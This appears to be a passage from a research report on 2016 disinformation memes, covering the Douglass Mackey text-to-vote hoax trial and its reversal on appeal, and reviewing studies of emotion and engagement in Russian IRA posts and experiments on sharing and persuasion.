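In messages from an earlier group, quoted by emptywheel, Mackey wrote that "Images work better than words" and proposed a meme to make liberals think their friends were secretly voting for Trump. In January 2016, Andrew Auernheimer, a neo-Nazi hacker known as Weev, suggested that they write a step-by-step manual, and Mackey offered a chapter on advertising industry methods.

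Mackey testified that he never edited pictures himself, though he sometimes asked others to. He could usually find one ready-made. Microchip told the jury that War Room members shared ideas and then looked for similar content on sites such as 4chan. By this account, coordination often meant choosing an image that a stranger had already made and deciding when to post it. Only image tracing can measure what share of the memes on Twitter came from 4chan.

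### #DraftOurDaughters

In the last two weeks of the campaign, War Room members took up the hashtag #DraftOurDaughters. Clinton had said that women should register for the draft, as men must. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, so registration alone would not have sent women to war. The memes were doctored pictures, some resembling Clinton's own advertisements, which suggested that she would send young women to war. At trial, Mackey explained the idea as "maybe she would send them overseas to fight".

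The campaign is a clear case of emotional framing. It started from a position Clinton really held, which made it hard to dismiss, and then invited parents to imagine a child in combat. Much of the emotional effect comes from the word "daughters", since "draft women" would have been a policy argument.

The trial record contains ten War Room posts on the subject, two from late on October 27 and eight from the next day. Mackey used the hashtag in 39 tweets between October 28 and 31. Prosecutors accepted that all of this was lawful political speech. They wanted to use it as evidence that Mackey routinely tweeted about topics after they appeared in the War Room, without commenting on them there. The timing fits their theory, but Mackey could also have noticed a popular hashtag in public.

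### The text-to-vote memes

The idea for the text-to-vote memes seems to have come from Britain. On September 26 a member of Madman #2 linked to a fake advertisement suggesting that people could vote on social media in the Brexit referendum, and asked whether the group could make something like it "for Hillary". Five minutes later another member wrote that "all dopey minorities fell for it".

Nobody raised the idea again for almost three weeks. In mid-October, members of the same group circulated images with instructions to vote by posting "ClintonKaine", for Clinton and her running mate Tim Kaine, on Facebook or Twitter. They suggested improvements and discussed the best time to post.

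The bluntest statement of purpose came from a user called HalleyBorderCol, who, according to emptywheel, wrote in the War Room on October 27, "let's depress illegal voter turnout with a nice hoax". Another member advised waiting until just before the election, so nobody would have time to debunk it. HalleyBorderCol answered that many people "will NOT hear that the rumour has been debunked", and two days later posted a version with a text number, 59925. A defender could point to the word "illegal", but a false voting method would mislead legal voters just as well. The appeals judges counted relevant War Room posts only from October 29, so they either set this exchange aside or placed it elsewhere.

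On October 30 members exchanged ten more messages in twenty minutes, mostly worrying that Trump's supporters might believe the images and stay at home. Microchip posted that the option was only for Clinton voters, and another member suggested complaining that it was unfair. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the whole thing was a joke, because people who thought the images would fool nobody had no reason to protect their own side from them.

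Others worked on the design. Anthime Gionet, who posted as Baked Alaska, asked for a text-message version of an earlier image, and a user called 1080p made the graphics look more like Clinton's.

Mackey posted his first text-to-vote meme on November 1. It carried Clinton's campaign logo, a photograph of a Black woman with a sign reading "African Americans for President Hillary", and instructions to "Avoid the line" and vote from home by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Shortly after midnight he posted a second image with similar directions in Spanish. He added #ImWithHer, a Clinton campaign slogan, and #GoHillary, although a stray space in the second tweet reduced that hashtag to "#Go". He also retweeted a third image from a user called nia4_trump, who had thanked him for "spreading the word".

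These images looked like a helpful reminder from the reader's own side. Unlike #DraftOurDaughters, they deceived without anger or fear. The use of a Black woman and of Spanish suggests that the makers were targeting Black and Spanish-speaking voters. Prosecutors showed that Mackey expected a close election and thought minority turnout might decide it. They also showed the jury a tweet in which he called Black people "gullible", according to Courthouse News' *Lack of evidence dooms far-right influencer's election interference conviction* (2025).

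Mackey's profile picture, with its Trump cap, appeared beside both of his tweets, and the image he retweeted came with the hashtag #MAGA. The appeals judges thought the hashtag was at odds with any plan to deceive Clinton's supporters. That is a fair point about the tweets but a weaker one about the images, because anyone who saved and reposted one would have left the cap and the hashtag behind.

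### Five thousand texts

The number in the memes was a working code controlled by a company called iVision Mobile. Clinton's campaign had seen similar images on message boards, and on October 29 it contacted the firm that supplied its texting software. That firm reached iVision the next day. By November 2, people who texted the code received an automatic reply that the advertisement did not come from Clinton's campaign.

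About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to 59925, and about 98% of them received the warning, leaving roughly 100 who did not. The government offered no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into failing to vote properly. The law it used punishes an agreement whether or not the plan succeeds, so the government did not need such evidence, and investigators may not have looked very hard for it.

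Some of the 5,000 who sent a text presumably believed the image, but others may have read about the hoax and wanted to see what would happen. The phone records do not show which senders believed it, and they do not include people who believed it but never sent a text.

### Microchip's testimony and the question of intent

Microchip was the government's main witness. He had pleaded guilty in April 2022 to the same kind of conspiracy, and the judge let him testify without giving his name because he was helping the FBI with other investigations. He told the jury he had hoped Clinton's voters would see his tweets "and then vote incorrectly". He described the War Room as a place for strategy and said its members had "kind of like a silent agreement", but conceded that nobody had ever stated one.

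Mackey's lawyer reminded Microchip that he had given the government a different account in an April 2021 interview. He had said then that there was no grand plan to stop people voting, that the groups were less organised than many believed, and that the aim was to push out as much content as possible. He changed his account before he signed a cooperation agreement, and a witness in that position has a reason to please prosecutors.

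His messages from 2016 do not have this problem, since he wrote them before he had anyone to please. In the October 30 exchange he told the War Room that he was "plotting" and would "have something soon". Earlier that month he marvelled that he had "gotten away with what I'm doing for so long", according to *What We Know About 'Microchip,' the FBI’s Far-Right Judas* (2023), a profile by the SPLC, a civil rights group that tracks extremists.

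The logs show a loose crowd of people who disliked Clinton, a few of whom spent parts of several days on a hoax. There is good evidence that those few intended to deceive. SPLC concluded from the trial that anonymous extremists had plotted "sophisticated ways to blunt voter turnout", but "sophisticated" seems too strong.

Mackey's motive is less clear. He testified that he thought anyone would know "you can't vote from home" and that he wanted to "rile up" the media and Clinton's campaign. This may well be true, but it does not rule out an intent to deceive voters. The memes could alarm reporters only if reporters thought some voters would fall for them.

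### From the charge to the acquittal

The FBI opened its investigation of Mackey in April 2018, under President Trump, after the press identified him as Ricky Vaughn. Prosecutors filed their complaint on January 22, 2021, two days after President Biden took office, and Mackey's supporters have always pointed to that date. The Justice Department's *Social Media Influencer Charged with Election Interference Stemming from Voter Disinformation Campaign* announced his arrest in Florida the following week.

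Prosecutors charged Mackey under Section 241 of the federal criminal code, which Congress first enacted in 1870 to protect Black voters in the South from organised terror. It forbids two or more people from conspiring to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. The jurors told the judge they could not agree, but she instructed them to keep trying, and on March 31, 2023, they found Mackey guilty. In October she sentenced him to seven months in prison, but an appeals court put the sentence on hold.

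On July 9, 2025, the three appeals judges unanimously reversed the conviction. They accepted that Mackey had posted the memes and that other members of the War Room had agreed to mislead voters, but found that the government had not proved that Mackey knew of this agreement and joined it.

The details weakened the prosecution's case. Mackey had left Madman #2 and Micro Chat around October 5, before most of the planning there. He still belonged to the War Room but had posted nothing in it for two weeks. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and the judges counted twelve in total about the scheme, all sent in two short bursts. Mackey said that he had muted the group and found his two images on 4chan, and the government did not dispute where he got them. He also had not followed advice given in the War Room to say that only Clinton's supporters could vote by text.

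Prosecutors had also told the jury that his retweet of nia4_trump showed two members of the War Room working together. On appeal they acknowledged that nia4_trump had not yet joined.

The government's best remaining argument was that if Mackey had read the War Room's messages about #DraftOurDaughters, he had probably also read the ones about voting a day or two later. The judges were willing to assume that he had read the first set, but found the inference about the second "too tenuous". They stressed that someone who silently reads a group's plan and then carries it out can be guilty of conspiracy. In this case, however, it was just as plausible that Mackey had found the same images on 4chan, independently of the group.

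The judges assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 covers lies about how to vote, and they did not rule on free speech. They also wrote that Mackey "may have" personally intended to make people cast invalid votes.

The ruling in Douglass Mackey's case was about evidence, and another troll who had posted more in the War Room might have lost. Several accounts claim that the decision went further. Courthouse News reported that the court had "agreed with" Mackey's lawyer, who had argued that deception falls outside the law. *Standing Tall for Freedom*, on Mackey's website, calls the ruling a "Landmark First Amendment Victory".

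According to the same website, the trial court entered the judgment of acquittal in September 2025. By then, X (formerly Twitter) had restored Mackey's original account, as The Post Millennial reported in *Ricky Vaughn meme account restored to X*. He said he planned to sue the federal government, according to The Daily Wire's *The Biden DOJ Tried To Imprison A Trump Supporter Over Memes*.

### Satire, fraud and free speech

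Jones Day's *Douglass Mackey secures unanimous appellate win* (2025), a notice by Mackey's lawyers, describes the memes as images that "sarcastically urged the public" to vote by text. *United States v. Mackey*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment written before the reversal, makes a fuller case for treating them as satire. It compares them to a *Hustler* magazine parody that invented an obscene story about the preacher Jerry Falwell. The Supreme Court protected that parody in 1988 because no reasonable reader would have taken the story for fact. The comment also argues that because memes nearly always contain something unserious and people make them in groups, a conspiracy law that reaches memes could scare many people out of joking.

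The comment's strongest complaint is procedural. Judge Nicholas Garaufis, who handled the case before trial, had written that the jury must acquit Mackey if it found that his tweets were satire. The jurors were eventually told to consider his intent to further the conspiracy, but they were not asked separately whether the tweets were satire.

The images themselves are hard to accept as satire. Unlike the *Hustler* parody, which was obviously absurd, the text-to-vote image looked like a campaign advertisement and gave a working number. Its only joke was that voting by text is impossible, which a reader had to know already. The satire argument is much more convincing for Mackey's account than for the image, because the account was full of signs that he was not a Clinton supporter.

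Garaufis had treated the case as one of fraud. American law protects many false statements, including a man's lie about winning a military medal, but not those that defraud people. In his view, Mackey's tweets concerned voting procedures and had little to do with political opinion, so they deserved less protection.

Jurecic (2024), in *Does a Civil Rights Law Prohibit Lies About Voting?*, describes the appeal hearing, where the two sides disagreed about how far such a principle would extend. Mackey's lawyer, Yaakov Roth, argued that Section 241 covers only coercion, such as by Klansmen outside a polling station. If it also covered deception, he said, the government could prosecute any lie about a candidate that put someone off voting. The judges asked him about a hypothetical volunteer who collects people's votes on slips of paper and throws them away. Roth replied that even this would not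 clearly violate the law.

Erik Paulsen, for the government, limited the offense to lies that make people think they have voted when they have not. A false story about a candidate may change how someone votes, but they can still cast a vote that counts. When Judge Reena Raggi asked about a false report on election morning that a candidate had died, Paulsen admitted that this was a "gray area".

His distinction is still a good one, and it correctly separates the two campaigns. #DraftOurDaughters misled people about what Clinton would do but left them free to vote, whereas the text-to-vote memes would have deprived anyone who believed them of a vote. Even Mackey's brief acknowledged that the First Amendment might permit a narrow law against knowing lies about the time, place and manner of an election. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who supported him on appeal, thought the same. Some states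 have such laws. The House of Representatives passed a federal version in 2007, and senators introduced another in 2021, but prosecutors had no federal law that specific in 2016.

### Trolls and the press

Mackey testified that one purpose of sharing the memes was publicity. Researchers had described the same habit among trolls for years, so he may not have made up this explanation for the trial.

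Whitney Phillips observed and interviewed trolls on 4chan and Facebook. In *This Is Why We Can't Have Nice Things* (2015), she argues that trolls and sensational news outlets benefit from each other. Trolls want a reaction from as many people as possible, and a television programme can provide one. In 2008 a troll posted on Oprah Winfrey's message board, pretending to speak for a paedophile network and boasting that it had "over 9,000" penises. The number was an old 4chan joke, but Winfrey solemnly read the post out on air.

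By 2016 some people were using these methods for politics. Alice Marwick and Rebecca Lewis (2017), in *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online*, describe how far-right groups and trolls planted material where reporters would find it. They blame the news business as much as the trolls. Outlets that depended on social media for stories, and on clicks for money, were easy to bait with anything new and outrageous. Phillips then interviewed dozens of journalists for *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018). Many worried that their critical stories about the far right had given it an audience. She advised reporters to wait to cover a story until it had spread beyond the community where it began.

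Observation and interviews of this kind explain what trolls wanted and how reporters felt about it, but provide few numbers. The Mackey case provides some, along with messages that closely match the fieldwork. In a private chat from around October 30, 2016, a member wrote "Buzzfeed took the bait", apparently about #DraftOurDaughters. After Twitter suspended Mackey on November 2, he opened a new account and posted a picture of CNN's report on his meme. He wrote that he had posted the meme "haphazardly" and that it had ended up on television news. Two days later he was back in the War Room and shared the tweet there.

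Mackey took the jury through government spreadsheets of the texts to 59925. By his reading, fewer than 100 people had texted before he posted, and about 100 more did so after his tweets. About 4,800 people texted after a Twitter user named Robert McNees drew attention to the images and BuzzFeed and other outlets reported on them. Mackey had an obvious interest in this reading, but the records were the prosecution's own. His reading also fits the 98% figure, because people who heard about the hoax from the news would mostly have texted after the warning was in place. The 5,000 texts therefore largely reflect news coverage and are a poor measure of how many people the trolls reached by themselves.

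The private messages record what members planned and how highly they rated their own influence, but they don't show how much influence the group had. Auernheimer called its reach "astonishing", Microchip wrote that he "spread like cancer", and on the night after the election Gionet announced that they had "meme'd reality". None of them had any way of knowing whether this was true. Mackey's follower count is also of limited use, because the 51,000 followers belonged to an account that Twitter had closed in early October, and he posted the text-to-vote memes from its replacement.

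Clinton's staff disagreed about whether to react. Jess Morales Rocketto, the campaign's digital organising director, testified that the images were "jarring" and a "big deal". According to a defence lawyer's summary of government interviews, other staff members said senior officials had not taken the images seriously, and one said colleagues had mocked her for taking them seriously.

Phillips's advice would have been to stay silent, and the text records seem to support her. But McNees had reported Mackey's first tweet to Twitter within an hour, and the company replied that the tweet broke no rules. Twitter removed the tweets and suspended the account only after several news organisations had covered the story.

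## Measuring emotion in the posts and its link to likes, shares and replies

The IRA's managers and the American trolls chose material that they expected to make people angry, proud or amused, and they treated the reactions as proof that it worked. To check this, researchers need a measure of each post's emotional content and a count of the reactions it received. The platforms' archives include the reaction counts, but researchers have had to measure the emotion themselves, and they disagree partly because they did so in different ways.

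### Four ways to score a post

The slowest method is to ask people to read each post and label it. At least two coders usually work separately, and the researchers then report how well they agree. A plain percentage is too generous, because two people who guessed at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement they would expect from chance:

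κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two coders each label half of the posts as angry, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance.

Word lists are much faster. *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (Silva, Giovanini and colleagues, 2020) used several, including LIWC, which counts words such as "crying", "grief" and "sad" as signs of sadness. Another, VADER, is meant for social media and combines ratings of how positive or negative each word is into a score between −1 and 1. Such a scale cannot distinguish one unpleasant feeling from another. An insult and a tribute to a dead police officer may both score as negative, although one expresses contempt and the other grief.

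A trained classifier is software that has learned from examples labelled by people. Vargo (2019), in *The Effects of Ad Negativity on Political Digital Advertising Engagement*, used one, Google's Perspective, to look for insults, hatred and threats in the IRA's advertisements. The labels needed to train a new classifier can be impossible to get. Liotsiou, Ganesh and Howard (2020), in *Predicting Engagement with the Internet Research Agency's Facebook and Instagram Campaigns*, studied posts that Facebook had given the Senate in confidence. They could not send these posts out for labelling, so they used VADER, which needs no labelled examples.

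The newest method is to have a language model label each post by following written instructions. Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, compared a model's emotion labels with word lists on 5,332 hostile tweets from state-backed campaigns. The result was 0.11 for fear and 0.06 for anger, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means complete separation. Tweets that the model labelled as disgust contained slightly fewer disgust words than the others. All the tweets were hostile, which left less variation to detect, but a finding about "anger" from one method still may not hold under another.

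### What a text-only score misses

In an invented example, a meme shows a photograph of a padlocked factory gate with weeds growing through it. The caption across the picture reads "Thank you, Hillary, for this great deal." The person who posted it has typed "Happy Monday, Ohio!" above the picture.

Most readers would see sarcasm and blame in the post. A researcher who applies a word list only to the typed message will record a cheerful greeting. Adding the caption from the picture makes the error worse, because "thank" and "great" count as positive words. The caption's meaning also depends on the picture. The same words would be sincere praise over a photograph of workers returning to a busy assembly line.

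In *Good News, Bad News*, Alvarez, Choi and Strover (2020) used a program with a separate category for sarcasm, and it classified 437 of 3,425 IRA advertisements as sarcastic. They acknowledge that they applied it only to the message accompanying each advertisement, not to the words inside the picture. Most research on emotion in the IRA's posts has the same limitation. Researchers often recorded whether a post had a picture but not what it showed, so they have measured emotion in the accompanying text better than in the memes themselves.

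### Facebook and Instagram posts

Liotsiou and colleagues, who had all worked on the Oxford team's report for the Senate, returned to the same Facebook and Instagram posts and added up every kind of reaction to each one. Facebook users had in effect labelled the emotions themselves by responding with Love, Haha, Wow, Angry or Sad, but Facebook supplied only the combined total of the five.

The reactions were very uneven. The median Facebook post received 229 and the most successful one 986,259. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, a model for counts in which a few cases are enormous. Its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between two of them translates into a ratio. Posts for right-wing audiences had a coefficient of 3.53 on Facebook and posts for Black audiences 2.57. The difference is 0.96, and e^0.96 is about 2.6, which means that a right-wing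 post could expect 2.6 times as many reactions as a similar post for Black users. On Instagram the ratio was 1.7. (A supplementary table gives much lower Instagram coefficients, but its labels appear to have slipped by one row, and the main table fits the raw averages better.)

The link between emotion and engagement is weaker than Liotsiou and colleagues suggest in their paper's summary, where they report that negative wording went with more engagement on Facebook. Their first model predicted about 16% fewer reactions for a post with the most positive score possible than for a neutral one. When they divided the four broad audiences into narrower ones, such as "Southern identity" or "veterans and police", the difference shrank to about 5%. Most of the apparent advantage of negative wording therefore came from which pages used it.

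A second type of model, which can fit curved relationships, showed a strong advantage in reactions on Facebook only for extremely negative posts, those scoring below about −0.98. On Instagram, very positive posts had the advantage. These results are compatible with the idea that strong feeling of either kind attracts reactions, but the researchers saw no consistent pattern on Instagram.

The result for pictures was equally unstable. Posts with a photo or video had more engagement in the model with broad audiences and less in the model with narrow ones. The result for links was clearer. Only 3.5% of Facebook posts had one, and those posts were predicted to get roughly a quarter as many reactions as the rest. Posts with shorter text also got more engagement. An operation that relied on pictures with few words and no links was at least well suited to the platforms.

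The models did not include each page's follower count. This is a serious gap because a dull post on a page with 300,000 followers will usually get more likes, shares and replies than a furious one on a page with 300. The researchers also had no posts from comparable American pages, so they could not tell whether the IRA's patterns were unusual, and they warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the page would take an experiment that changed only the wording.

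### Conflicting results from the advertisements

The advertisements are public, so more people have studied them. Chris Vargo and Toby Hopp of the University of Colorado examined 2,517 of them, using software and manual coding to find inflammatory, obscene and threatening language. Users clicked on them about 3.7 million times in 40.5 million showings, a rate of 9.2%, compared with 0.9% to 1.8% for typical digital advertisements. According to CU Boulder's *In politics and pandemics, Russian trolls use fear, anger to drive clicks*, appeals to fear and anger did best. Swearing and words like "idiot" and "terrorist" also helped, but blatantly racist language did not.

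Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018), in *Senator, We Sell Ads*, also found that the most effective advertisements were less positive, but Alvarez and colleagues found the opposite. Each additional point on their sentiment scale, which ran from −21 to 21, was associated with about 30 more clicks, while sarcasm was associated with 287 fewer. Silva and colleagues likewise concluded that positive advertisements were more engaging.

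Both positive findings are weaker than they look. To limit the influence of a few extreme cases, Alvarez and colleagues replaced each advertisement's clicks with the average for all advertisements with the same sentiment score. Their best model explains 51% of the variation in those averages but would explain much less of the variation between individual advertisements.

Silva and colleagues compared 432 advertisements that had at least 2,188 clicks with 2,854 that had fewer. The popular group had a higher average VADER score, 0.17 against 0.08. Their table also splits the score into positive and negative parts, which show that the popular advertisements were much less negative but no more positive. Nearly twice as many of them were neutral, so "less hostile" would describe them better than "positive".

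Spending mattered more than tone. Silva and colleagues found that it was the best predictor of high engagement in all six of the models they compared. The IRA spent about 7,300 rubles on the average popular advertisement and about 900 on the average less popular one. Popular advertisements averaged 21 times as many clicks, but they were also shown nearly 18 times as often. Dividing average clicks by average showings gives about 9.6% for the popular group and 8.0% for the rest, so most of the difference in clicks came from how often the advertisements were shown.

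Facebook's auction also makes it harder to link emotion to clicks. Alvarez and colleagues explain that Facebook gives better placement to ads it expects users to act on, based partly on the ads' past performance. An early lead in clicks can therefore bring more views and then more clicks. Vargo found that clicks also rose as the IRA used more targeting options, and a narrow audience of sympathetic people may click on almost anything that mentions them.

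The studies also measured different things. Vargo and Hopp looked for particular kinds of hostile language, while the others measured overall tone. CU Boulder quotes an advertisement that read "Take care of our vets; not illegals", which is affectionate towards one group and hostile to another. A word list may well count "care" as positive, so both sets of findings could be right about an advertisement like this one.

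### Accounts posing as Black activists

On Twitter, researchers could include more information about each account. Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022), in *Black trolls matter*, analysed 5.2 million IRA tweets after removing the agency's retweets of other people. They started from Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren's classification of the accounts into types such as Right Troll, Left Troll and Fearmonger (accounts that spread invented news). Three coders then reviewed the 218 Left Trolls and found that 107 posed as Black activists.

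About 73% of the Black activist accounts' tweets received at least one retweet, compared with about 20% of all tweets. The full dataset was too large and uneven for the regression to work, so the researchers drew 500 tweets from each of nine account types, ran the model, and repeated the process a thousand times. They controlled for followers, tweet length, hashtags and other features.

The average coefficients for retweets were 2.86 for accounts posing as Black activists, 2.10 for other left-wing accounts and 1.77 for right-wing ones. A tweet from a supposed Black activist would therefore be expected to get about three times as many retweets as a similar tweet from a supposed conservative. The gap was about as large for likes but only about 1.3 to 1 for replies, a difference that is small compared with the uncertainty in each individual model.

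The expected number of retweets was more than five times as high for tweets with an image as for tweets without one. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that posts with pictures did better, though it applies to all images, not only memes.

Freelon and colleagues also checked whether the IRA had inflated its own engagement numbers. Other IRA accounts supplied about 3% of all the retweets, and well under 1% of the retweets for the three political types. The researchers could not check likes in the same way.

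These findings seem to contradict those from Facebook, where right-wing posts did better than posts aimed at Black users. The platforms had different users, and the researchers used different categories and controls. The IRA's emotional strategy may also have differed. An abstract in Clemson University's *Literature and Data*, a reading list on the IRA, reports different patterns of sentiment on Facebook and Twitter, with strong evidence of negative emotion aimed at Black identity. On Twitter, the IRA's right-wing accounts averaged fewer reactions per tweet than its Black activist accounts, but they collected more in total (25.0 million against 22.7 million) because they tweeted almost three times as much.

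Freelon and colleagues classified the false accounts rather than the people who responded to them, so their results don't show that Black users were especially easy to deceive. Freelon and Lokot (2020) studied the people who responded in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*. They collected 2,057,747 replies to IRA accounts and grouped users who had replied to the same accounts. About 47.5% of the users were in four right-wing groups, 16.5% in a left-wing group and 14% in one concerned with Black American issues. They also estimated the politics of a sample of users from the accounts those users followed, and found that people mostly replied to trolls who appeared to share their views.

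The tweets with the most replies appealed to group identity in different ways. @ten_gop, a fake Republican account, claimed that Clinton had covered up an investigation into child trafficking. @crystal1johnson celebrated a boy who won a spelling competition and added, "These things go unnoticed!" The first tweet invites outrage at an enemy and the second invites pride with a little resentment, but reply counts do not distinguish between these emotions.

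Freelon and Lokot did not measure whether the replies agreed with the tweets. Someone who shared an account's politics may still have written to correct it. Almost half of the replies date from 2017, so they are better evidence about whom the IRA reached over its lifetime than about the election.

### Who passed the tweets on

Badawy, Addawood and colleagues focused on 2016 and on retweets in *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018). Their collection contained 13.6 million tweets, and 720,558 of its users had retweeted an IRA account at least once. To estimate users' politics, the researchers first labeled about 10,000 users as liberal or conservative based on the news sites they had linked to. Software then spread these labels through the network, giving each user the label most common among the people connected to them by retweets. When the researchers tested the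 method on users whose labels they already knew, about 84% of its labels were correct.

Liberals who retweeted the trolls outnumbered conservatives who did, 446,979 to 273,546, but the conservatives posted more tweets, 5.6 million to the liberals' 1.7 million. The researchers concluded that conservatives did most of the amplifying. They say in their abstract that conservatives tweeted about eight times as much, but the figure in their table and conclusion is just over three times.

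Even that ratio does not quite measure amplification, because it includes everything these users tweeted in the collection. Only about 3.5 million of the 7.4 million tweets were retweets of trolls, and the table does not divide those by politics. But even if all 1.7 million of the liberals' tweets had been retweets of trolls, conservatives would still have made slightly more than half of the troll retweets. The true share is probably higher, but errors in labelling users could raise or lower it.

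This does not conflict with the success of the Black activist accounts. Badawy and colleagues counted the total activity of a group of users, while Freelon and colleagues estimated how well an average tweet performed over several years. A small number of very active conservatives could dominate the total without much affecting the average tweet's performance.

### Sorting hostile tweets by target

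Researchers often summarise an influence campaign by the share of its posts that software flags as hateful. Ferrara argues that this share can mislead because the software usually detects hostility in general. It may count an attack on Muslims, an insult to Republicans and a denunciation of Saudi foreign policy equally as "hate".

Ferrara studied the problem in 25.08 million tweets from seven campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments, including 8.8 million tweets from 3,479 IRA accounts. The first of the method's two stages used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to filter for tweets that were hostile or divisive towards some group. The model classified only 40,464 pairs of a tweet and a possible target, which Ferrara had selected by searching for suitable cues. A pair counted as hostile only if the model flagged it under both a permissive prompt and a stricter one, which left 5,457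 items.

In the second stage, the model recorded details such as each tweet's target and storyline, and a fixed rule used these details to assign the tweet to one of three categories. Attacks on people for characteristics such as religion, race or nationality counted as identity hate, attacks on parties, politicians or ideologies as partisan, and attacks on governments or their foreign policy as geopolitical. The rule separately marked content that dehumanised people or called for harming or excluding them.

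| Campaign | Identity | Partisan | Geopolitical |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| Second Russian campaign | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Iranian campaign A | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Iranian campaign B | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| Venezuelan campaign A | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Venezuelan campaign B | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| Bengali-language campaign | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| All seven | 50.1% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

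A single hate rate would hide these differences. Almost all the hostile items in the first Venezuelan campaign were partisan abuse, while most of the IRA's attacked people for their identity. Calling all 5,457 items hate would roughly double the figure under Ferrara's definition. Only 18.7% of them both attacked an identity group and either dehumanised people or incited others against them.

The first stage, the gate, is more reliable than the second, the sorting rule. The gate agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.82 on 100 representative tweets, while the sorting rule agreed with an expert at a kappa of only 0.52 on 110 items. Two human experts who sorted a harder subset agreed with each other at 0.44, so the rule did about as well as a second person would have.

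Better software may not solve this. Ferrara gave 102 borderline tweets to three experts and 19 language models and asked only whether each tweet was hostile. Agreement between the experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50, and no model's agreement with their majority exceeded 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement was 0.71 with one expert but 0.36 with another. A campaign's measured hate rate therefore depends partly on whose judgment the researcher treats as correct.

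The IRA's 61% is a share of the items Ferrara had already selected as hostile, not of everything the agency tweeted. In a random sample of 2,000 IRA tweets, the lower estimate for the most severe identity attacks was at or close to zero.

The 61% figure also changed when Ferrara repeated the analysis on a different release of IRA tweets, using Linvill and Warren's account types. Partisan attacks outnumbered identity attacks, by 57% to 42% of hostile items among Right Trolls and by 59% to 38% among Left Trolls. This second sample contained only English tweets that were not retweets, which may explain the difference. Right Trolls aimed 61% of their identity attacks at Muslims and 24% at immigrants, while Left Trolls most often attacked ethnic or racial groups.

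## Experiments and surveys on emotion, sharing and persuasion

Experiments can separate the effect of a post's emotion from that of the page that posted it, because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. Psychologists have proposed at least five ways emotional framing could help a meme, three by making people more likely to share it and two by making them more likely to believe it. A meme can have one of these effects without the other.

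### Why people share

The simplest explanation for why some emotions lead to more sharing is arousal, meaning how worked up a person is. Anger, anxiety and amusement are high-arousal feelings, while sadness and contentment are low-arousal ones. Jonah Berger, a marketing professor, argued in 2011 that arousal makes people share things. Dupuis and Williams (2020), in *Information Warfare*, summarise the work as showing that anxiety made people more willing to share than sadness did, and amusement more than contentment.

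In one of Berger's experiments, students either jogged on the spot for a minute or sat still, then read a neutral news article that they could email to others. About 75% of the joggers emailed it, compared with 33% of those who sat. Everyone read the same article, so its content cannot explain the gap. But only 40 students took part, so the true gap could be much smaller, and the article was not about politics. If Berger is right that arousal increases sharing, a meme that evokes only pity should spread less than one that turns pity into anger, as the IRA's post about homeless veterans did.

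William Brady and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate" and "shame". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, mostly from users who shared the author's politics. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would be expected to get about 1.7 times (1.2³) as many retweets as a tweet with none.

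Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) tried the same model on other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also built a deliberately absurd model for comparison, which predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared, and it performed about as well. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a replication, its analysis fixed in advance, and a pooled analysis of the available data. They still found a positive association, but a smaller one. Tweets with moral and emotional words probably do get somewhat more retweets, but none of these studies assigned the words at random, so the words may not be the cause.

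Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) examined about 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing party or its politicians was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that a post would be shared. Such words predicted sharing better than negative or moral-emotional words did. In *The composition and amplification of mainstream political memes*, Collier, Kim and Murray studied 3,879 memes from popular partisan Facebook pages, covering the national elections from 2016 to 2022. Uncivil memes were shared more, as were memes about issues that a party had long owned or that had newly emerged.

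These results are also correlations. People who follow a partisan page already support one side, so a high share count there is evidence of enthusiasm among supporters but little evidence of how anyone else reacted.

### Why people might believe

People are more inclined to accept a claim that comes with a related picture, even if the picture is no evidence for it. Eryn Newman and colleagues (2012) showed people trivia claims, such as one that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, with or without a photograph of the subject. People were more likely to call a claim true when they saw the photograph. The usual explanation is that a picture makes a claim easier to imagine, and people take this ease as a sign that the claim is true.

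Newman and colleagues found in 2015 that the effect depends on contrast. It appeared when the same person saw some claims with photographs and others without, but largely vanished when one group saw only claims with photographs and another saw only text. Almost every post on Instagram had a picture, so the IRA's memes there should have gained little from having one.

Humour is the other proposed route to belief. People often resist persuasion when they recognise it, a reaction psychologists call reactance, but they may not recognise it in a joke. Shawn Geniole and his colleagues offered this explanation after testing humorous memes about people who oppose vaccines. According to PsyPost (2022), they suggested that viewers became less defensive because they took the memes as entertainment, with no expert telling them what to do. They did not test this explanation.

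Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2022) found that the memes raised people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, but the effect weakened once a safe and effective vaccine had been announced. They called the evidence preliminary. Memes may change people's intentions more easily while a decision is still hypothetical. If so, they may have less influence on voters by November, when most have had months to make up their minds.

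Humour can also make a message easier to dismiss. Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007) gave students comedians' material about social issues. The students argued back less than they did with serious versions, but they also dismissed the message as a joke, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The study found some signs that the humorous material became more persuasive after a week, perhaps because people remembered the point and forgot that it was a joke.

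### Feminist Ryan Gosling

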